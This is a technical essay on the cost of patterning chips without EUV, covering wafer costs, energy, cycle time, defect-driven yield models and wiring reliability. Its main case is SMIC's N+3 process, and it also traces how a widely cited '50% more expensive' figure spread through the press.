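Mallik, Vansumere and colleagues at imec built the best-known public model of wafer cost before anyone used EUV in production. In *The need for EUV lithography at advanced technology for sustainable wafer cost* (2013), they predicted that a wafer would cost 30% more at 20 nm than at 28 nm, and another 70% more at 14 nm if chipmakers stayed with immersion scanners. They predicted that EUV would cut the cost of the 14 nm wafer by 30%.

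The size of that 30% saving depends on the baseline. If a 28 nm wafer costs 100, a 14 nm wafer made with immersion scanners costs 221. Taking 30% off 221 puts the EUV wafer at 155, which makes the immersion wafer 43% more expensive. But Mallik and colleagues describe the saving as "normalized to 28nm wafer cost". If they mean 30% of the 28 nm wafer's cost, the EUV wafer costs 191 and the immersion wafer is only 16% more expensive.

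The saving also depended on a speed that EUV scanners had yet to reach. Mallik later discussed the model's results for the 7 nm generation with Semiconductor Engineering. At 150 wafers an hour, EUV was up to 30% cheaper, depending on the layer. It broke even with immersion at these speeds:

| Layer | Break-even speed of EUV scanner |
|---|---|
| First metal layer and the connections below it | 50 to 60 wafers an hour |
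| Local wiring at the transistors | 70 to 90 |
| Gates | about 85 |

EUV did best on the metal layers because it saved the most masks there and let designers draw wires that turn corners, which makes the chip smaller. At the time, the strongest practical light source limited EUV to about 50 wafers an hour, so it barely broke even on its best layers. Chipmakers hesitated then because of these figures, but the figures are a poor guide to costs today.

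Korczynski's comparison covers a much finer pitch, 22 nm, at which EUV also needs multiple patterning. He compared several routes, including two EUV exposures, EUV with SADP, and four immersion exposures. The immersion and EUV routes cost about the same per wafer pass. He still favoured EUV because it would scrap fewer chips and take less time, neither of which is included in the cost per wafer pass.

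*EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing*, a workshop talk by Snyder, Light and Niroomand (2021), estimates the cost of each patterning method relative to the others. Two of the three worked for the memory maker Micron, which was then shipping advanced memory chips made without EUV. The lithographer Frederick Chen has used the estimates to argue for immersion, but the talk distinguishes memory from logic. Memory chips consist mostly of regular arrays, which were hard to print evenly with EUV at an affordable dose. In logic, which has irregular wiring, one EUV exposure could replace four or five immersion masks.

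Most newer figures are available only to paying customers. TechInsights' *Strategic Cost and Price Model* (2025), for example, covers 300 mm factories in detail and projects their costs to 2030 and beyond. Free estimates have long been scarce. Jones (2020) noticed in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that several articles on wafer prices were all quoting one paper, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

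### The case for immersion

Chen, writing on SemiWiki, disputes that EUV saves money. He argues that two immersion exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four are cheaper than two EUV exposures. He adds that immersion scanners need less maintenance and energy.

Patel, Koch and Graphein reached a similar conclusion when they compared two generations of EUV scanner. They found that printing a layer twice on the cheaper machine cost less than printing it once on the newest one, because each exposure needed a lower dose and went faster. The lithographer Harry Levinson makes the same point about dose in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV*, but he thinks it offsets only a little of the extra cost.

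The worked example partly supports Chen. Two immersion loops cost $124, almost the same as one EUV loop at $128. Two would be clearly cheaper only if each cost much less than half as much to run as an EUV loop. Three immersion loops cost $186, which fits a conference report by the design-software company Cadence that EUV was cheaper than triple patterning with older scanners.

Chen is roughly right if one EUV exposure replaces two immersion exposures. But two immersion exposures can't make N+3's lowest wires, which need SAQP and several cuts. For the critical metal layers at 7 nm, Semiconductor Engineering gives a ratio of three to one, and the Micron talk cites ratios of four and five to one. ASML and its customers supplied many of the examples in that talk, but the geometry of cutting also suggests a ratio above two to one.

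Chen does include cuts when he compares whole generations. He also assumes that EUV needs a separate cut at a 40 nm pitch and double patterning at finer pitches, which brings the ratio back towards two to one. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel described a metal layer that took three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps, which is good evidence that EUV layers become complicated too. EUV's advantage is clearest at pitches that it can print in one exposure but immersion cannot print in two. N+3's lowest wires are close to the fine end of that range.

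His comparison leaves out floor space and yield, which was part of Korczynski's reason for preferring EUV. David Fried of Coventor, which simulates chip manufacturing, told Semiconductor Engineering that SAQP with three cuts could take 60 operations per layer. A cleanroom has a fixed area, so the extra etching and deposition tools take up space that could have held machines for more wafers. EUV scanners are also bulky, but a factory that uses them needs fewer other machines.

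### Energy

By Chen's figures, two immersion exposures use half as much energy as one EUV exposure, SADP uses about two-thirds as much, and four immersion exposures use just under 85% as much. Even on these figures, four exposures lose most of the saving.

The energy comparison also depends on speed, because an EUV scanner's light source draws a lot of power however slowly the wafers go through. An EUV scanner uses about ten times as much power as an immersion scanner, according to imec. *Chipmaking's new environment presented at IEDM* (Edwards, 2020) summarises a 2020 keynote in which imec's Sri Samavedam said that SAQP could use as little as half the energy of an EUV line running at 40 wafers an hour, but that EUV began to use less energy at 100 wafers an hour. A separate imec analysis that year put the break-even point for critical metal lines at 110. More recently, imec (2025) found that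 switching a 7 nm process from immersion to EUV significantly lowers the energy used per wafer. That contradicts Chen for the generation closest to N+3.

Energy matters more for emissions than for cost. Applied Materials estimated that an EUV loop uses 25 kWh per wafer, which costs $2.50 at an assumed 10 cents per kWh, or 2% of the loop's $128. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* puts a scanner's consumption at up to 10.2 GWh a year, or about 10 kWh per pass at the speed assumed earlier. The other 15 kWh would go to the rest of the loop. An immersion loop also needs most of that 15 kWh, so adding loops soon cancels out the energy saved by the immersion scanner.

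### Days per mask layer

Extra steps also take time. Cycle time is how long a wafer spends in the factory from start to finish, and managers often express it in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. Before 7 nm production began, the magazine expected these totals without EUV:

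| Process | Mask layers | Days in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40 to 50 | about 40 |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | 60 |
| 7 nm | 80 to 85 | 80 to 85 |
| 5 nm | 100 | 100 |

Most of this time is waiting. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and none can move on until the whole lot is done. A scanner may need only a minute per wafer, yet 45 minutes can pass before a robot takes the lot away. The lot then queues for the next machine, and the queues lengthen as the factory gets busier. By Little's law, the total cycle time equals the work in progress divided by the rate at which new work starts, so a factory that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month takes three months to finish each one.

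For N+3's lowest wires, SAQP with three cuts takes four masks, while EUV takes one or two. At 1 to 1.5 days per mask, SAQP adds 2 to 4.5 days for this layer. Lercel said that EUV could save at least a month on a whole 7 nm chip. This is consistent with ASML's estimate of 34 lithography steps with immersion alone and 9 with EUV alone, since the 25 extra steps would take 25 to 38 days. TSMC's N6 uses both immersion and EUV. If it has five EUV layers, and each replaces four immersion masks, making the chip without EUV takes 15 more masks and two to three weeks longer.

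The direct cost of the delay is small. If a wafer has an average value of $5,000 while it is in the factory and capital costs 10% a year, a month's delay costs about $40.

The delay does more harm by slowing learning. Engineers who change an early step often have to wait for the finished chip to find out whether the change worked. They can do this four or five times a year in a factory with an 80-day cycle, and six times in one with a 60-day cycle. Running several experiments at once and inspecting wafers partway through helps, but some faults only show up in electrical tests at the end. Designs that need more masks also delay the first wafer, because the mask shop has more to write and check before it can start.

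### The 50% report

The figure quoted most often in the press, that SMIC's 5 nm wafers cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, began as a statement about prices. In February 2024 the Financial Times, citing three people close to Chinese chip companies, reported that SMIC had to charge 40 to 50% more than TSMC for products from its 5 nm and 7 nm processes. The newspaper also put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's. *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*, from Today in the Markets, reproduces the story.

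TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, repeated both figures and credited the Financial Times, according to a quotation on the hardware site TechPowerUp. Sohail's Wccftech article, *SMIC’s 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*, credited TrendForce but compared the price figure with TSMC's production costs, and so began to treat a price as a cost.

The same numbers reappeared in March 2025 in a note from Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker. TechPowerUp quotes a tipster's summary on X, which puts SMIC's costs 40 to 50% above TSMC's and its yield at roughly one-third of TSMC's. Wccftech reported on the note, and TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) then cited Wccftech for the claim that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost 50% more. TrendForce was therefore repeating a figure it had helped to spread. Kiwoom may have had its own evidence,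 but the match with the Financial Times makes that doubtful.

The figure's meaning had also changed. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* is a translated Korean news article in which Kiwoom's analyst, Park Yoo-ak, expects the price to be 50% higher because of the low yield. In that case, the 50% already includes the scrapped dies, and multiplying it by a yield penalty would count them twice.

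The numbers don't fit together well whether the 50% premium applies to the die or the wafer. The article gives yields of about 30% for SMIC and over 90% for TSMC, so SMIC gets a third as many working dies from a wafer of the same design. If each die sells for 1.5 times TSMC's price, SMIC earns only half as much per wafer, although its wafers cost more to make. If the premium applies to the wafer, each working die costs 4.5 times as much. Engineers cited by Asia Times said that 5 nm chips made with immersion scanners could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. But they put SMIC's yields at 50% for 7 nm and 30 to 40% for 5 nm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SMIC's yields are a third of TSMC's at both nodes.

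SMIC was still preparing its 5 nm line when the Financial Times story appeared, so any price for it was a quotation or a forecast. The process eventually used for Huawei's phone chips is about as dense as TSMC's N6 and much less dense than N5, so it is wrong to compare SMIC's and TSMC's prices as if they were for the same node. Prices also include profit. SMIC has room to charge more because Huawei can't take its most advanced designs to TSMC, but state support may let it charge less. The story is decent evidence that SMIC's customers were paying a premium in early 2024, but it doesn't show what a wafer costs to make.

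### The wafer's share of the penalty

The loop costs give a more useful, though rough, estimate. Suppose again that N6 has five EUV layers and that a factory without EUV needs four immersion masks for each. Each of those layers then costs $248 instead of $128. This adds $600 to the wafer, or 6% if the wafer costs $10,000. Varying the running costs as before gives a range of about 4 to 13%. The true figure is probably towards the upper end because the estimate leaves out the sidewall steps.

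Doing without EUV adds more to the cost of a wafer as chips become denser. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV on more than ten layers, and a wafer is priced at $17,000, according to Snyder and colleagues. Using five immersion masks instead of EUV for each of ten layers would add about $1,800, or 11% of that price, with a range of 7 to 21%. The increase would be a larger share of the manufacturing cost, since the price includes TSMC's profit. SMIC would face an added cost of this size on a process like the projected N+4.

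These estimates of the same-density penalty overlap with the lower reading of imec's 2013 forecast. A reasonable guess is that processing an N+3 wafer costs 5 to 20% more than processing an equally dense wafer with EUV, and that the difference could reach 40% at the density of N5. The STEEL Team and colleagues also conclude that N+3 can't match N6 on cost, though they don't quantify the difference. Experts interviewed for *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that pushing immersion much further will be worth the expense.

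A chipmaker can tolerate an increase of 5 to 20%. Mallik told Semiconductor Engineering that any new generation normally raises the cost of a wafer by 20 to 25% at first. A drop in yield can raise costs far more. If yield falls from 90% to 50%, each working die costs 80% more even when the wafer costs no more to process.

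## Why more steps and larger dies lower yield

Two kinds of fault ruin dies on a wafer. Random defects are specks, scratches and pinholes that can appear anywhere, and one in the wrong place ruins a die. Systematic errors follow a pattern. For example, a film may be too thin around the rim of the wafer, or a layer of wires may be slightly out of line with the connections below. Multiple patterning makes both kinds of fault worse, and random defects ruin a much larger share of large dies than of small ones.

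### Forty more chances to fail

If each step leaves 99.9% of dies unharmed, 40 steps leave 96% unharmed (0.999⁴⁰). At 99.5% per step, the figure falls to 82%. Forty is a realistic count of the extra steps N+3 needs compared with N6. N+3 uses perhaps 15 more masks, each with an exposure and at least one etch, and the remaining steps deposit the sidewall films and etch them into shape.

Boning's MIT lecture *Control of Manufacturing Processes* (2008) distinguishes particles from defects, because a conducting particle causes a short circuit only if it touches two wires that should be separate. N+3's lowest wires are about 10 nm apart, so particles too small to matter on older chips can connect them.

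Lin (2015), in *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes*, reasonably argues that we can't assume several immersion exposures cause more defects than one EUV exposure, because the two kinds of scanner cause different defects. An EUV mask reflects light, and a bump of only 3.4 nm on its surface can spoil the reflection. At the end of 2014, blank EUV masks averaged 34 defects of 23 nm or larger, though mask makers have had more than a decade to improve on those figures. A particle that lands on a mask also does more damage than one on a wafer, because the scanner prints it in every later copy. Lin also notes that coating, baking and drying can cause defects with any scanner, and a factory that prints one layer with four masks does those steps four times.

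Random defects often reduce yield less than systematic ones. In 2002 and 2003, Robert Leachman of Berkeley and Neil Berglund studied yields at five chipmakers. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) reports that systematic losses were larger than random ones in eight of the eleven products they analysed. Those factories worked at 350 to 130 nm, and the researchers counted sudden bursts of particles as systematic, so the proportion may not hold for SMIC. But lithography losses grew as the companies pushed k1 lower, and N+3 runs close to the limit. All but one of the companies had also begun to send each wafer back to the same scanner for every critical layer. This made production less efficient, but the gain in yield outweighed the loss. If a factory does the same with four masks for a single layer of wiring, its wafers have to queue for the same scanner four times.

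### Where the edges land

A wire that is in the wrong place or has the wrong width may not reach the via it should touch, which is a vertical connection between wiring layers. Engineers measure both faults together as edge-placement error, the distance between an edge and its intended position.

Mack and Adel (2023), in *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, work out how this error arises when a factory cuts self-aligned lines. In their example, lines 14 nm wide repeat every 28 nm, and a cut 28 nm wide should reach 7 nm past the line on both sides. The margin on one side is:

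margin = cut width / 2 − line width / 2 − overlay error

If the margin falls to zero, a sliver of the line survives and joins two wires that should be separate. All three quantities vary from place to place. If they vary independently, the spread of the margin (its standard deviation) follows from theirs:

margin spread² = (cut-width spread² + line-width spread²) / 4 + overlay spread²

A width error matters less than an overlay error of the same size, because a line that is 2 nm too wide has each edge only 1 nm out of place, while a 2 nm overlay error shifts the whole cut by 2 nm.

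Mack and Adel assume width spreads of 1.2 nm for the cut and 0.92 nm for the line, and they accept one failed cut in a million. That limit is generous, since a chip with 100 million cuts would have 100 bad ones. If overlay has a spread of 0.8 nm, the average misalignment can lie anywhere within a window 3.5 nm wide. The window shrinks to 2 nm at a spread of 1.0 nm and to 0.5 nm at 1.2 nm. With perfect average alignment, the formula gives 0.2 failures per billion cuts at a spread of 0.8 nm, 23 at 1.0 nm and 790 at 1.2 nm, which is about 4,000 times as many as at 0.8 nm.

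The cut also has to stop before it reaches the next line, which is another 7 nm away across the gap. The width of the gap depends on the core lines and the thickness of the sidewall films, so it adds to the total variation. The cut is therefore more likely to damage the next line than to leave the intended line unbroken, because the margin is the same in both cases but the variation is larger for the next line.

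Self-alignment removes part of the problem. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) explains which edges benefit. An edge next to a sidewall stays in place however far the second mask shifts. An edge that the second mask defines moves with that mask, making the wire wider or narrower. This can happen where two cells meet without a core line at the boundary. Flipping one cell can bring a core line, and therefore a protective sidewall, to where it is needed. The position of a cut still depends on its own exposure.

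Sidewalls also don't align vias that a factory prints in several passes. Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, simulated a 7 nm via layer that takes four masks. Without overlay errors, the gap between neighbouring vias had a three-standard-deviation spread of about 4.5 nm. When they shifted each mask randomly, with a spread of 4 nm on the same measure, the spread of the gaps typically rose above 7 nm, though the average gap hardly changed.

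The increase is so large because neighbouring vias come from different masks, and both masks can shift. Two independent errors of 4 nm combine to √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 nm, and adding the original 4.5 nm in the same way gives 7.2 nm. If each mask's error were 1.5 nm, the threshold in the first Dutch rule on DUV scanners, the total would be 5.0 nm.

Excluding overlay, Ai and colleagues traced more than 80% of the variation in via size to exposure, and the rest to deposition and etching. That split depends on how much variation they allowed at each step, and they warn that the absolute errors depend on calibration.

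Misalignment also builds up from layer to layer. If a factory prints a layer in two exposures and aligns the next layer with one of them, the next layer's position relative to the other exposure includes both alignment errors. Lin describes a stack of three layers, printed in two, three and two exposures, in which the longest chain of alignments doubles the overlay error. Printing the layer above in a single exposure doesn't shorten the chain. A factory gets the full benefit of single exposures only if it uses them for every layer that needs critical alignment, so a handful of EUV scanners would solve only part of SMIC's alignment problem. Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues (2015), in *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node*, also describe using EUV for all critical layers as the more straightforward option, though they had ASML's products to promote.

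Steps that don't use a scanner can also worsen alignment. Lin compares two wafers, one with a titanium nitride film and one without. The film warped the first wafer, which had an overlay error of 8.0 nm, compared with 5.2 nm for the other.

### Why large dies suffer most

The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall independently and that any one of them kills a die. If A is the area of the die and D is the defect density (the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre), the average die has A × D defects. The Poisson distribution gives the chance that a die has none:

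Y = exp(−A·D)

Defect densities from separate steps add up, as Leachman points out, so the model also shows how the damage from extra steps grows with die size. If the 40 extra steps leave 96% of 137 mm² phone chips unharmed, they would leave 79% of 800 mm² dies unharmed. Dies of that size are close to the largest that chipmakers can produce. If the steps leave only 82% of the phone chips unharmed, the share for the large dies would fall to 31%.

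Another version of the model counts critical mask layers, on the grounds that a few difficult layers cause most of the fatal defects:

Y = 1 / (1 + A·D)ⁿ

Here D is the defect density of one critical layer and n is the number of such layers. If each layer adds 0.01 defects per square centimetre, going from 10 critical masks to 25 lowers the phone chip's yield from 87% to 71%. The yield of the 800 mm² die falls from 46% to 15%.

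The research group Epoch AI uses the Poisson model to compare phone chips with AI processors. It takes the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, and assumes 70% of the dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12% and a 400 mm² die 35%. The 70% is an assumption, and published estimates of SMIC's real yields vary widely.

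The 12% is probably too low even if the 70% is right. Defects tend to cluster, and ten defects on one die do no more harm than one. The negative binomial model allows for this:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A small α means defects are strongly clustered. When α is above about 10, the formula gives almost the same answers as the Poisson model. With α at 2, the phone chip's 70% yield implies a density of 0.285 defects per square centimetre, and the 800 mm² die yields 22%. Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies under 25 mm², or for larger ones that average less than one defect, but the 800 mm² die averages two.

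Losses that don't depend on die size would raise the estimate too. To compare factories, Leachman assumed that half of all losses were of this kind. On that assumption, the phone chip's 70% yield is the product of an 85% yield that is the same for any die size and an 82% yield that falls as area grows, and the Poisson model gives 27% for the 800 mm² die. A factory can estimate the real split from its own wafers by treating neighbouring dies as one larger die, first in pairs, then in threes and fours, and measuring how quickly yield falls as the groups grow.

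A wafer also holds fewer large dies to begin with. A common estimate for a 300 mm wafer, with A in square millimetres, is:

die sites = π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The table uses this formula and divides a wafer cost of $10,000 by the number of good dies.

| | 137 mm² | 400 mm² | 800 mm² |
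|---|---|---|---|
| Die sites per wafer | 459 | 143 | 65 |
| Yield, Poisson | 70% | 35% | 12% |
| Good dies | 321 | 51 | 8 |
| Cost per good die | $31 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Yield, clustered (α = 2) | 70% | 41% | 22% |
| Good dies | 321 | 58 | 14 |
| Cost per good die | $31 | $170 | $700 |

The 800 mm² die has 5.8 times the area of the phone chip but costs 23 to 40 times as much. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the same inputs to calculate how many working chips a fixed budget buys. At the table's prices and yields, $1 million buys 100 wafers, enough for about 32,000 working phone chips or 800 to 1,400 working large dies.

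Epoch AI estimates the phone chip's output advantage at 30 times, which matches a calculation that ignores incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. But a phone chip does far less computing than an AI processor, so the number of dies is a poor measure of capacity. A wafer of phone chips provides four to seven times as much working silicon by area as a wafer of 800 mm² dies. This is probably why Huawei has moved to smaller dies for its AI processors. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) predicts that this approach will give reasonable yields.

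Estimating the same-density penalty requires baseline yields from a factory with better tools. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives example values for 7 nm technology of 0.09 defects per square centimetre and an α of 10. With these values, a 137 mm² die yields 88% and an 800 mm² die yields 50%. Relative to that baseline, Epoch AI's assumed density makes the phone chip about a quarter more expensive and the 800 mm² die four times as expensive. If α is 2 at both factories, the large die costs 2.5 times as much. Neither density was measured on a real N+3 or N6 line, but a gap in defect density always adds more to the cost of a larger die. A chipmaker might therefore be able to afford the penalty on phone chips but not on the largest AI processors.

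### Selling dies with faulty parts

These figures count only flawless dies, but chipmakers also sell flawed ones, a practice called salvage. In Boning's example, a factory ships 30 of every 100 chips and sorts them into three speed grades, so the slower ones still bring in some money. He also explains that designers put spare cells in a chip's memory, which the factory uses to replace cells that fail.

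AI processors have many identical cores, so a factory can switch off the faulty ones and sell the die as a slightly slower model. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) treats a die as functional if enough of its working cores remain connected to one another.

Suppose an 800 mm² die has 32 cores of 20 mm² each and 160 mm² of shared circuitry. At Epoch AI's defect density, each core has a 95% chance of working and the shared circuitry has a 66% chance. All 32 cores work on 19% of dies, and multiplying that by the 66% chance for the shared circuitry gives the 12% yield in the table. If the factory accepts dies with at least 28 working cores, 98% of dies have enough, and the yield rises to 65%. A wafer then provides 42 saleable dies instead of 8, at about $240 each, but customers lose up to one-eighth of the computing power.

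Salvage helps most at the factory with more defects. At 0.09 defects per square centimetre, the same rule gives a yield of 87%. With salvage, the large die costs only about a third more at the higher defect density, instead of four times as much. Epoch AI's 12% is therefore a poor guide to how many large AI processors SMIC could sell. The result depends on the design, because a defect in the shared circuitry still ruins the die. Salvage also does little against systematic errors, since a misaligned layer can damage every core at once.

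### A simulated yield score

In *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai, model patterning, yield and circuit design together. They vary seven features of a future process, including the pitch and width of the lowest wires. The model allows three ways to pattern those wires: SAQP with an immersion scanner, a standard EUV scanner, or the newer EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.55.

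For each design, the software simulates 100 random variations in exposure, mask position and film thickness. It draws the resulting wires and applies six pass/fail checks:

- Vias must overlap the wires by at least 70%.
- Cuts may leave no more than 2 nm² of metal behind.
- Neighbouring cuts must be more than 8 nm apart.
- No cut may break a power line by accident.
- Edges must lie within 3 nm of their intended position in one direction.
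- They must lie within 0.5 nm in the other direction.

The yield score is the share of the 100 variations that pass all six. The cost score adds up the costs of masks, exposures, depositions, etches and process control, with a surcharge for pitches close to the limit of the chosen route. The team took many of the cost figures from its industrial experience.

Yang and colleagues compare four designs, with yield scores from 0.75 to 0.85 and cost scores from 6.47 to 7.84. A design that an expert chose by hand is the cheapest but has the lowest yield score. The most compact design has the highest cost score. With the design that has the best yield score, the layout software can't wire up one large test circuit without breaking the design rules.

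Scores like these can rank designs that share the same assumptions, but they can't predict a factory's actual yield. The team calls its pass limits exploratory, and a looser limit than 0.5 nm could raise the scores. The checks cover only the lowest wires and their vias, and they leave out particles. The ranking is also uncertain. With 100 trials, a score of 0.80 has a standard error of up to 0.04, so chance could explain part of the difference between 0.75 and 0.85. Yang and colleagues don't break the yield scores down by patterning route, so the study doesn't show whether SAQP loses more dies than EUV.

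### Finding the fault

To find the faults they need to fix, engineers scan a sample of wafers at several points in the process. They compare each scan with the previous one, which shows roughly where in the process each new defect arose. After the finished wafer is electrically tested, they lay its map of failed dies over the defect maps to work out how often each kind of defect makes a die fail.

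"We work on the problems that we can see," one company said in Leachman's survey. Particles are usually easier to see than malformed or misplaced structures, so a factory with poor instruments may spend its time on cleanliness while alignment errors continue to ruin dies.

Good measurements also save wafers. After an exposure and before the etch, a factory can strip off the resist and print the pattern again. Mack and Adel designed their formula for deciding whether to do this. If the overlay reading is wrong, the factory may reprint good wafers or etch bad ones. With SAQP and three cuts, it must make that choice four times for a single layer.

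Scanners also need measurements to correct overlay errors. Lin describes a set of nine distorted wafers on which a simple six-term correction left errors of up to 3 nm. Adding 12 more terms reduced them to 1 nm and cut the share of readings outside the limits from between 1.5% and 2.7% to no more than 0.15%. A factory has to measure overlay at many points on the wafer to calculate that many terms.

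Restrictions on inspection tools can therefore lower yield even at a factory that keeps all its scanners. KLA and Applied Materials, both American, and Lasertec of Japan dominate the market for these tools, according to the research firm Yole Group. Fortune (2025) reported that China had no domestic alternative to KLA's inspection tools, and quoted an interviewee as saying that foundries "will do anything to acquire metrology tools". According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese toolmakers have since nearly matched foreign ones in cleaning, etching and deposition but remain much weaker in metrology and lithography.

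The controls on measuring tools are looser for packaging than for wafers. Epoch AI lists the tools that check the alignment of bonded dies as uncontrolled.

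## How thin margins affect the reliability of finished chips

A die fails its factory test if two wires touch or a connection is missing, but it usually passes if two wires are merely too close together. If a misplaced via leaves 5 nm of insulation instead of the intended 10 nm, the chip may work when it ships and fail two years later in a data centre. The chipmaker pays for dies that fail the factory test, but the customer bears much of the cost when a chip fails in use.

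Chipmakers find and discard some of the weakest chips by running them hot and at a raised voltage before sale, but they can't wait to see how long the rest will last. As Bashir explains in *Backend Dielectric Reliability Full Chip Simulator* (2013), circuits have to work for ten years, so engineers apply high voltage to test structures and use a formula to estimate how long they would last at normal voltage.

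### How wiring wears out

The insulation between neighbouring wires always leaks a little current, and it can break down as damage builds up. Wong (2012), in *Time Dependent Dielectric Breakdown in Copper Low-k Interconnects*, reviews the competing explanations. In one, the electric field speeds up stray electrons, which create defects when they hit the material. In another, the field breaks weak chemical bonds directly. Once enough defects link up, current rushes through and the wires short-circuit.

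Chan and Kahng, in *Post-Routing Back-End-Of-Line Layout Optimization*, use this formula for the time to breakdown:

lifetime = A × exp(−γ × (V / S)^m)

V is the voltage between the wires and S is the distance between them, so V / S is the electric field. Engineers fit A and γ to test results. The exponent m depends on which explanation they accept, and is often 0.5 or 1. Wong counts eight rival models, none of which could predict lifetimes at low fields for a wide range of materials. Two models can give similar results for a test that lasts hours but very different predictions for ten years of use.

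The other mechanism is electromigration, the drift of metal atoms along a wire. Moving electrons push the atoms, and a gap eventually opens and breaks the circuit. Engineers estimate the average lifetime with Black's equation, which *The Study of the Reliability of Complex Components during the Electromigration Process* gives as:

lifetime = A / jⁿ × exp(Q / kT)

Here j is the current density, Q is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. A narrower wire carrying the same current has a higher current density. Temperature has an even larger effect. If Q is 0.8 electronvolts, a wire at 95°C lasts half as long as one at 85°C.

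### The cost of a lost nanometre

Misalignment mostly affects the first mechanism, because it narrows the gap. Beyer, Demuynck and colleagues (2009), in *The reliability margin of interconnects for advanced memory technologies*, used double patterning to make copper test wires about 50 nm apart. They held a constant voltage across the gaps at 100°C and used the breakdown times to estimate that the wiring would last ten years at 1.4 megavolts per centimetre (MV/cm), one year at 2 MV/cm and one month at about 2.2 MV/cm.

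They also simulated misaligned vias between wires 30 nm apart. A shift of 5 nm raised the local field by 50%, and a shift of 10 nm more than doubled it. With the 5 nm shift, the narrower gap alone would raise the field by only 20%. The rest of the increase comes from the field concentrating at the corners of the misplaced via.

Suppose a designer expects wiring to last ten years at 1.4 MV/cm. Next to a via that raises the field by 50%, to 2.1 MV/cm, the insulation would last between a month and a year. This estimate is rough because it applies a simulation of 30 nm gaps to measurements of 50 nm gaps. The three measured lifetimes also fall too steeply at the end to fit the formula with any of the usual exponents.

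It takes 7 volts to produce a field of 1.4 MV/cm across a 50 nm gap, far more than a logic chip uses, so wires that far apart had plenty of margin. N+3's lowest wires are only about 10 nm apart, so at an assumed 0.75 volts the field between them is 0.75 MV/cm before any misalignment. The table uses the formula to compare these gaps with the 80 nm gaps in Chan and Kahng's experiments, with m at 0.5 and γ at 15.5, values Chan and Kahng take from earlier work. It gives lifetime as a share of a perfectly aligned gap's lifetime.

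| Gap narrows by | 80 nm gap at 1 V | 10 nm gap at 0.75 V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nm | 97% | 48% |
| 2 nm | 93% | 21% |
| 3 nm | 90% | 7% |

The table leaves out the effect of sharp corners, which would make the losses larger, and the starting lifetime, which might be far longer than ten years. In *Opportunities for further BEOL technology scaling using power-law IMD TDDB model*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested double-patterned wiring from 14 and 10 nm processes for up to eight months. They found that the formula with m at 0.5 was too pessimistic, and that models of this type stop working when the gap is below about 18 nm. N+3's wiring may therefore last longer than the formula predicts, although losing a nanometre could still shorten its life just as sharply.

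### Why self-aligned wires last longer

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) keeps the spacing between lines fixed, so only the vias can be out of place. With litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), the lines can be misplaced as well. In *Effect of line-overlay and via-misalignment on dielectric reliability for different patterning schemes*, Croes, Ciofi and colleagues (2014) simulated both methods and calculated the highest voltage at which the wiring would still last long enough. Compared with perfect alignment, misaligned vias lowered that voltage by 26% with SADP, while misaligned vias and lines together lowered it by 43% with LELE.

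Sidewall films also help with rough edges. Beyer and colleagues calculated that two ordinary wires 30 nm apart and 25 micrometres long will very probably have a spot where bulges face each other and raise the electric field to about 1.5 times its normal strength. In a self-aligned pattern, a bulge on one wire faces a matching dent in the next, so the gap stays the same width, though the field is still somewhat stronger at the tip of the bulge.

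SMIC uses SAQP for N+3's tightest wires, which avoids much of the harm repeated exposures would do to the gaps between lines. The vias and cuts are the bigger worry because their positions still depend on separate exposures. Yang and colleagues set the 8 nm minimum between cuts in their model because they treat narrower gaps as a breakdown risk.

Gaps of 10 nm can be reliable in principle. *Three-Dimensional Modeling of BEOL TDDB* (Fang, Ciofi and colleagues, 2025) predicts that gaps of 7 nm can last ten years if the factory combines EUV with sidewall patterning, and that gaps of 5 nm could last as long if the vias are also fully self-aligned. These predictions assume that alignment and spacing vary only within certain limits, and SMIC would have to meet similar limits with immersion scanners.

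### Clues in the N+3 cross-sections

In cross-sections of Huawei's phone chip, the lowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which could affect the chip's lifetime. If two neighbouring wires are equally deep and carry the same current, the current density is 12% higher in the narrower one. Black's equation, with an assumed current-density exponent of 2, gives the narrower wire a 20% shorter life.

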